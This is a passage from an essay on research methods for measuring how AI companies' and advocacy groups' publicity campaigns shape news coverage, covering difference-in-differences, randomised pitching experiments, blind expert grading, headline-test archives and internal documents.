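Two coders who checked 500 of these decisions agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82. They often disagreed when the release and the report both described the same event, such as a press conference. A reporter at the press conference could have written the same article without reading the release.

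AI companies' announcements would cause this problem constantly. If OpenAI publishes a technical report, holds a press briefing and sends out a release on the same morning, a reporter who repeats the company's claims could have got them from any of the three. Distinctive mistakes are better evidence of the source. If a release gives the wrong figure for a test result and an article repeats it, the reporter almost certainly got it from the release or from someone who had copied it.

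That last possibility matters because news outlets often copy one another. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2019) traced how stories spread among French news media. A quarter of them reappeared on another outlet's site in under four minutes, and only 33% of online content was original. A campaign that persuaded one news agency might therefore appear to have persuaded 50 newspapers. Researchers should group copies of the same article and count the first separately from the rest.

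Text matching also misses a phone call that gives a reporter an idea but no wording. Even a perfect match does not show what the newspaper would have printed otherwise. It might have run the same story with a different quotation, or printed something unrelated to AI.

Finding the source of a story does not rule out other causes. Haselmayer and colleagues found that newspapers were more likely to use messages from parties their readers favoured, especially when the messages were also newsworthy. A successful AI campaign may likewise have needed receptive readers and a good story. If so, a match between its messages and the coverage would be evidence for all three explanations.

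### Comparing outlets that received a pitch with outlets that did not

Researchers can estimate how a campaign's pitches (direct offers of stories to reporters or editors) affect coverage by comparing outlets that received a pitch with similar outlets that did not. They need a complete list of whom the campaign approached and when, including everyone who ignored it, and a count of stories at both groups of outlets for many weeks before and after the pitches.

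The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an advocacy group pitches stories about AI risk to some newspapers and not to others:

| Invented example: AI-risk stories per outlet per week | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets that received the pitch | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Outlets that did not | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The group might claim credit for all eight extra stories. But the other outlets published six more without being asked, perhaps because an AI system had just caused an accident. If both kinds of outlet would otherwise have moved alike, the effect of pitching is

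(12 − 4) − (10 − 4) = 2

Pitching therefore accounts for two of the eight extra stories. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that coverage at the outlets would have changed by the same amount without the campaign, even if it started at different levels. That assumption can fail in at least two ways.

Copying between outlets makes the campaign look weaker than it was. Suppose one of the six extra stories at the other outlets was copied from a newspaper that had received the pitch. Without the campaign, those outlets would have gone from 4 stories to 9, an increase of five. Pitching would then account for three of the eight extra stories at the outlets that received it, plus the copied story, but subtracting six from eight would still give two.

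Pitching the keenest outlets has the opposite effect. A good publicist approaches editors who are already becoming interested in AI. If their newspapers would have reached 11 stories a week without any pitch, the campaign added only one, and the rest of the apparent gain came from choosing the right editors. If both problems occur together, they may partly cancel out, and nobody could tell from the four totals in the table.

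Build American AI concentrated its campaign for data centres on Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, so researchers could compare coverage in local newspapers there with coverage in similar states. They would have to check whether coverage had followed similar trends in both sets of states for months before the campaign, since Build American AI may have chosen those three because data centres were becoming controversial there.

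Random assignment would remove the bias from pitching the keenest outlets, and it is feasible. In autumn 2014, Graves, Nyhan and Reifler, in *Understanding innovations in journalistic practice*, ran an experiment on 1,689 political reporters at 82 American newspapers. They wanted to know what makes reporters check politicians' factual claims. They sent some reporters emails and letters about the prestige of fact-checking among journalists, and sent others messages about how much readers want it. A control group received neither. The researchers then counted articles that mentioned fact-checking over about six weeks:

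| Newspapers in the experiment | Average number of articles mentioning fact-checking |
|---|---|
| No reporters received messages | 0.25 |
| Half received the audience message | 0.76 |
| All received the audience message | 1.06 |
| Half received the prestige message | 1.06 |
| All received the prestige message | 1.44 |

In the planned comparisons between newspapers, only the prestige message had a statistically significant effect, and that was on a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. The researchers could not show that it worked better than the audience message. When they compared individual reporters, neither message had a significant effect. Still, this is direct evidence that a few letters from outsiders can change what newspapers publish, at least on a subject they have barely covered.

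Graves and colleagues sent messages to only half the reporters at some newspapers to test whether those reporters would influence the other half. The other half mentioned fact-checking slightly more often than reporters at the control newspapers, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An experiment on AI pitches could use the same design to detect copying within newsrooms, though it would also need to track copying between them.

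The experiment has two weaknesses that a study of AI coverage would probably share. It counted keywords, which cannot distinguish an article that checks a claim from one that merely mentions fact-checking. The researchers had planned to have coders judge this but gave up because the coders disagreed too often. The experiment also left out *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, the newspapers that AI companies and advocates would most want to influence.

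An advocacy group or company could run such an experiment by tossing a coin to decide whether to pitch each outlet on its list. Few would want to publish evidence that their publicity had failed or had worked too well, so they should register the plan publicly before they start.

### Comparing weeks instead of outlets

Some stories spread so widely that no unaffected outlet is left for comparison. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, dealt with this by treating the whole United States as a single subject and comparing one week with the next. They studied whether news stories make people discuss public issues, which is an effect of coverage rather than a cause of it. But their experiment shows that researchers can randomise what real news organisations publish.

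They recruited 48 mostly small outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. Many were left-leaning publications such as *The Nation* and *Truthout*. Each experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and between two and five outlets volunteered to cover it. The outlets agreed on a specific subject and wrote their articles in advance.
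2. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news. They avoided immigration, for example, if the president was about to give a speech on it.
3. They tossed a coin to decide in which of the two weeks the articles would run.
4. They compared the number of posts about the policy area on Twitter (now X) in the two weeks.

The outlets largely did as they had agreed, publishing an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area in the weeks chosen for publication and 7.72 in the others. King and colleagues found that the extra three or so articles led to 13,166 additional posts over the week, equal to about 63% of a normal day's total, or roughly 10% of a week's.

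A coin flip determined the week, so neither the outlets' enthusiasm nor a rising public mood can explain the difference. A campaign could test its own influence in the same way, by preparing a pitch that does not depend on breaking news, choosing two quiet weeks and flipping a coin to pick the week to send it. Any coverage that outlets copied from each other would then count as part of the campaign's effect instead of hiding it.

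The method is slow. Each national experiment yields only one comparison, so King and colleagues needed 35 of them over 18 months, after three years of negotiation and trial runs. They kept adding experiments until the results were statistically significant, which can produce false positives, though they used simulations to check that this had not misled them. The method also assumes that the effect fades within a week. That was reasonable for their articles, which lost 96% of their daily readers between the first day and the sixth, but it would not be for a story like Coxon's, which was still producing new articles more than two weeks later. Finally, an experiment run only in quiet weeks cannot show what a campaign achieves when the news is frantic.

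Newsrooms also have good reason to refuse such experiments. Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation* notes that letting researchers decide what to cover and when contradicts any reputable outlet's code of ethics. King and colleagues overcame this objection by letting journalists choose the subjects and write the stories, and by randomising only the date of stories that could run in either of two weeks.

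Larger organisations may agree to take part too. Anand, King and colleagues worked with Focus Online, one of Germany's biggest news sites, on four experiments about the effects of true and false news, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025). An editor's choice between the two strongly affected readers' factual beliefs but had almost no effect on their political attitudes, at least in the short term. Sponsored content, which anyone can buy, affected factual beliefs nearly as much. An AI campaign might therefore influence what the public believes without changing any news stories, so its effect on public opinion is poor evidence of its effect on journalism.

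### Asking experts to grade articles blind

If poor technical knowledge causes bad AI coverage, reporters with more expertise should make fewer mistakes on the same story. To test this, researchers would collect many articles about one announcement, such as Anthropic's claims about its hacking model, and remove the names of the reporters and outlets. At least two experts would then grade each article against questions written beforehand, checking whether it describes the result correctly, mentions the test conditions, and distinguishes what the company measured from what it predicts.

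The researchers would also need to know what training each reporter had, how long they had covered the subject, and roughly how long they had to write the story. The experts should grade the company's announcement by the same rules, to separate mistakes the reporter repeated from those the reporter added.

No published study appears to have graded AI coverage by reporters' expertise in this way. The nearest precedent is *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), a trial run with nine British press offices on 312 press releases. The team picked some releases at random and suggested wording for them that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" when a study had found only a correlation. Two researchers then coded the 2,257 resulting news stories without knowing which releases had received suggestions.

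Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the press release had been randomly assigned to receive suggestions about its claims, and 52% when it had not. This small difference probably understates what careful wording can do. Press offices rejected 24 of the 59 changes suggested to releases' main claims, and many releases in the comparison group were already careful, so the two groups were not very different. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release was actually careful and 32% when it was not. But that comparison was not randomised, and press offices that write carefully may differ in other ways, for instance by promoting simpler studies.

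An AI company could run a similar trial by putting a test's artificial conditions in the first sentence of some randomly chosen announcements and near the end of others. If headlines included the conditions more often when the announcement opened with them, the company's presentation would be part of the problem. If headlines still left them out, editors' taste for drama would be a better explanation, since even an untrained reporter can copy a first sentence.

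The company might not lose any attention by making a careful announcement. Adams and colleagues found no sign that cautious releases got less coverage. In another study of health news, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, 34% of press releases with exaggerated advice led to news stories, compared with 53% of those without. Releases that exaggerated a causal claim led to news stories somewhat more often than those that did not (66% against 49%), but that difference could have been due to chance. These results agree with Sumner and colleagues' earlier finding on exaggeration, though health studies don't cover anything equivalent to a claim that everyone might die.

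Blind grading can fail if experts recognise a famous article or work for a company that the article criticises. Specialist reporters also tend to have specialist editors, so an advantage that seems to come from the reporters' training may come from the newsroom. Comparing specialist and general reporters at the same outlet would help separate the two. Blind grading would not suit coverage of extinction forecasts, because graders who disagree about the forecast would mark the same article differently.

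### Using archives of headline tests

If audiences drive alarming coverage, alarming headlines should attract more readers. News organisations that show different headlines to randomly chosen visitors already have the data to test this. For each test, researchers need every headline, how many people saw it and how many clicked on it, and a record of which headline the editors then used.

The best public source is *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021), which contains 32,487 tests from the website whose records Robertson and colleagues used to study negative words. In June 2024, Matias (2024) described how the team had found problems in the archive after publishing it. Matias, Munger and colleagues report in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* that visitors were probably not assigned properly at random between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, which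 may affect 7,004 tests (22%). A headline shown mostly to visitors who click on everything would get more clicks regardless of its wording. Those dates fall within the period that Robertson and colleagues studied, so the small effects they found need to be checked without the suspect tests.

Even a flawless archive of headline tests shows only which of the editors' headlines readers prefer. It is much more useful alongside a record of what the editors decided. If calm headlines about AI usually win but a newspaper keeps using frightening ones, its readers' preferences don't explain that choice. If frightening headlines win and the newspaper then commissions more articles like them, audience demand is affecting its choice of stories.

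Headline tests cannot show whether popularity makes other outlets take up a story. A story that is popular on social media may be a good one that journalists would have covered anyway. In *Social Media Influence Mainstream Media*, Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2022) tried to separate popularity from newsworthiness, using 531 million French-language tweets and 1.2 million articles from August to November 2018. They looked at how well connected a user was, since well-connected users' posts usually spread further, and at how busy Twitter was, which partly determines how far. They controlled for each factor separately and used the interaction of the two as a source of popularity unrelated to the story's merits. By this estimate, 50% more tweets before the first article appeared raised the number of articles at each outlet by 17% of the average.

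The effect was larger at outlets with no paywall or a soft one, which fits the audience explanation because free sites depend more on clicks. Yet popularity on Twitter did not predict how often people later shared the articles on Facebook, the researchers' rough measure of readership. Editors may therefore have been acting on a mistaken idea of what their readers wanted. These were early results from part of the data, and they assume that the timing affected newsrooms only through a story's popularity, which nobody can fully test. But a similar study of X in September 2026 could estimate how much of Coxon's coverage came from the popularity of his posts and how much from his news.

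### Obtaining internal documents

Internal documents are the best evidence of what a campaign intended, as the tobacco companies' files showed. They can also reveal pressure that isn't visible in published stories. The most useful records are dated lists of pitches, contracts, messages between publicists and reporters, and newsrooms' notes on stories they rejected. Researchers might get them through lawsuits, leaks, official filings or voluntary disclosure.

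These documents are weaker evidence that a campaign changed coverage. A public relations firm has an incentive to claim credit to its clients for articles that would have appeared anyway. An email in which a publicist boasts of having "placed" an article shows contact with the newspaper, but the reporter may already have been working on the subject for weeks. The reporter's own notes and drafts would be better evidence, though news organisations rarely release them and have good reasons to protect their sources.

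Lawsuits also tend to expose one side more than the other. OpenAI subpoenaed records from nonprofits that had criticised it, and those nonprofits had no matching power to demand OpenAI's. If one side's emails become public and the other's stay private, the exposed side will look like the only one with a campaign. Finding nothing in the emails is also hard to interpret, because people arrange many interviews by phone.

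Such records may be most valuable for making the other comparisons possible. From a complete list of pitches, including those that reporters ignored, researchers would learn which outlets to compare and from what date. In the Coxon case, they could use booking records from the public relations firm DEY to find out when it started work and which programmes it approached, then compare those with similar programmes it had not approached.
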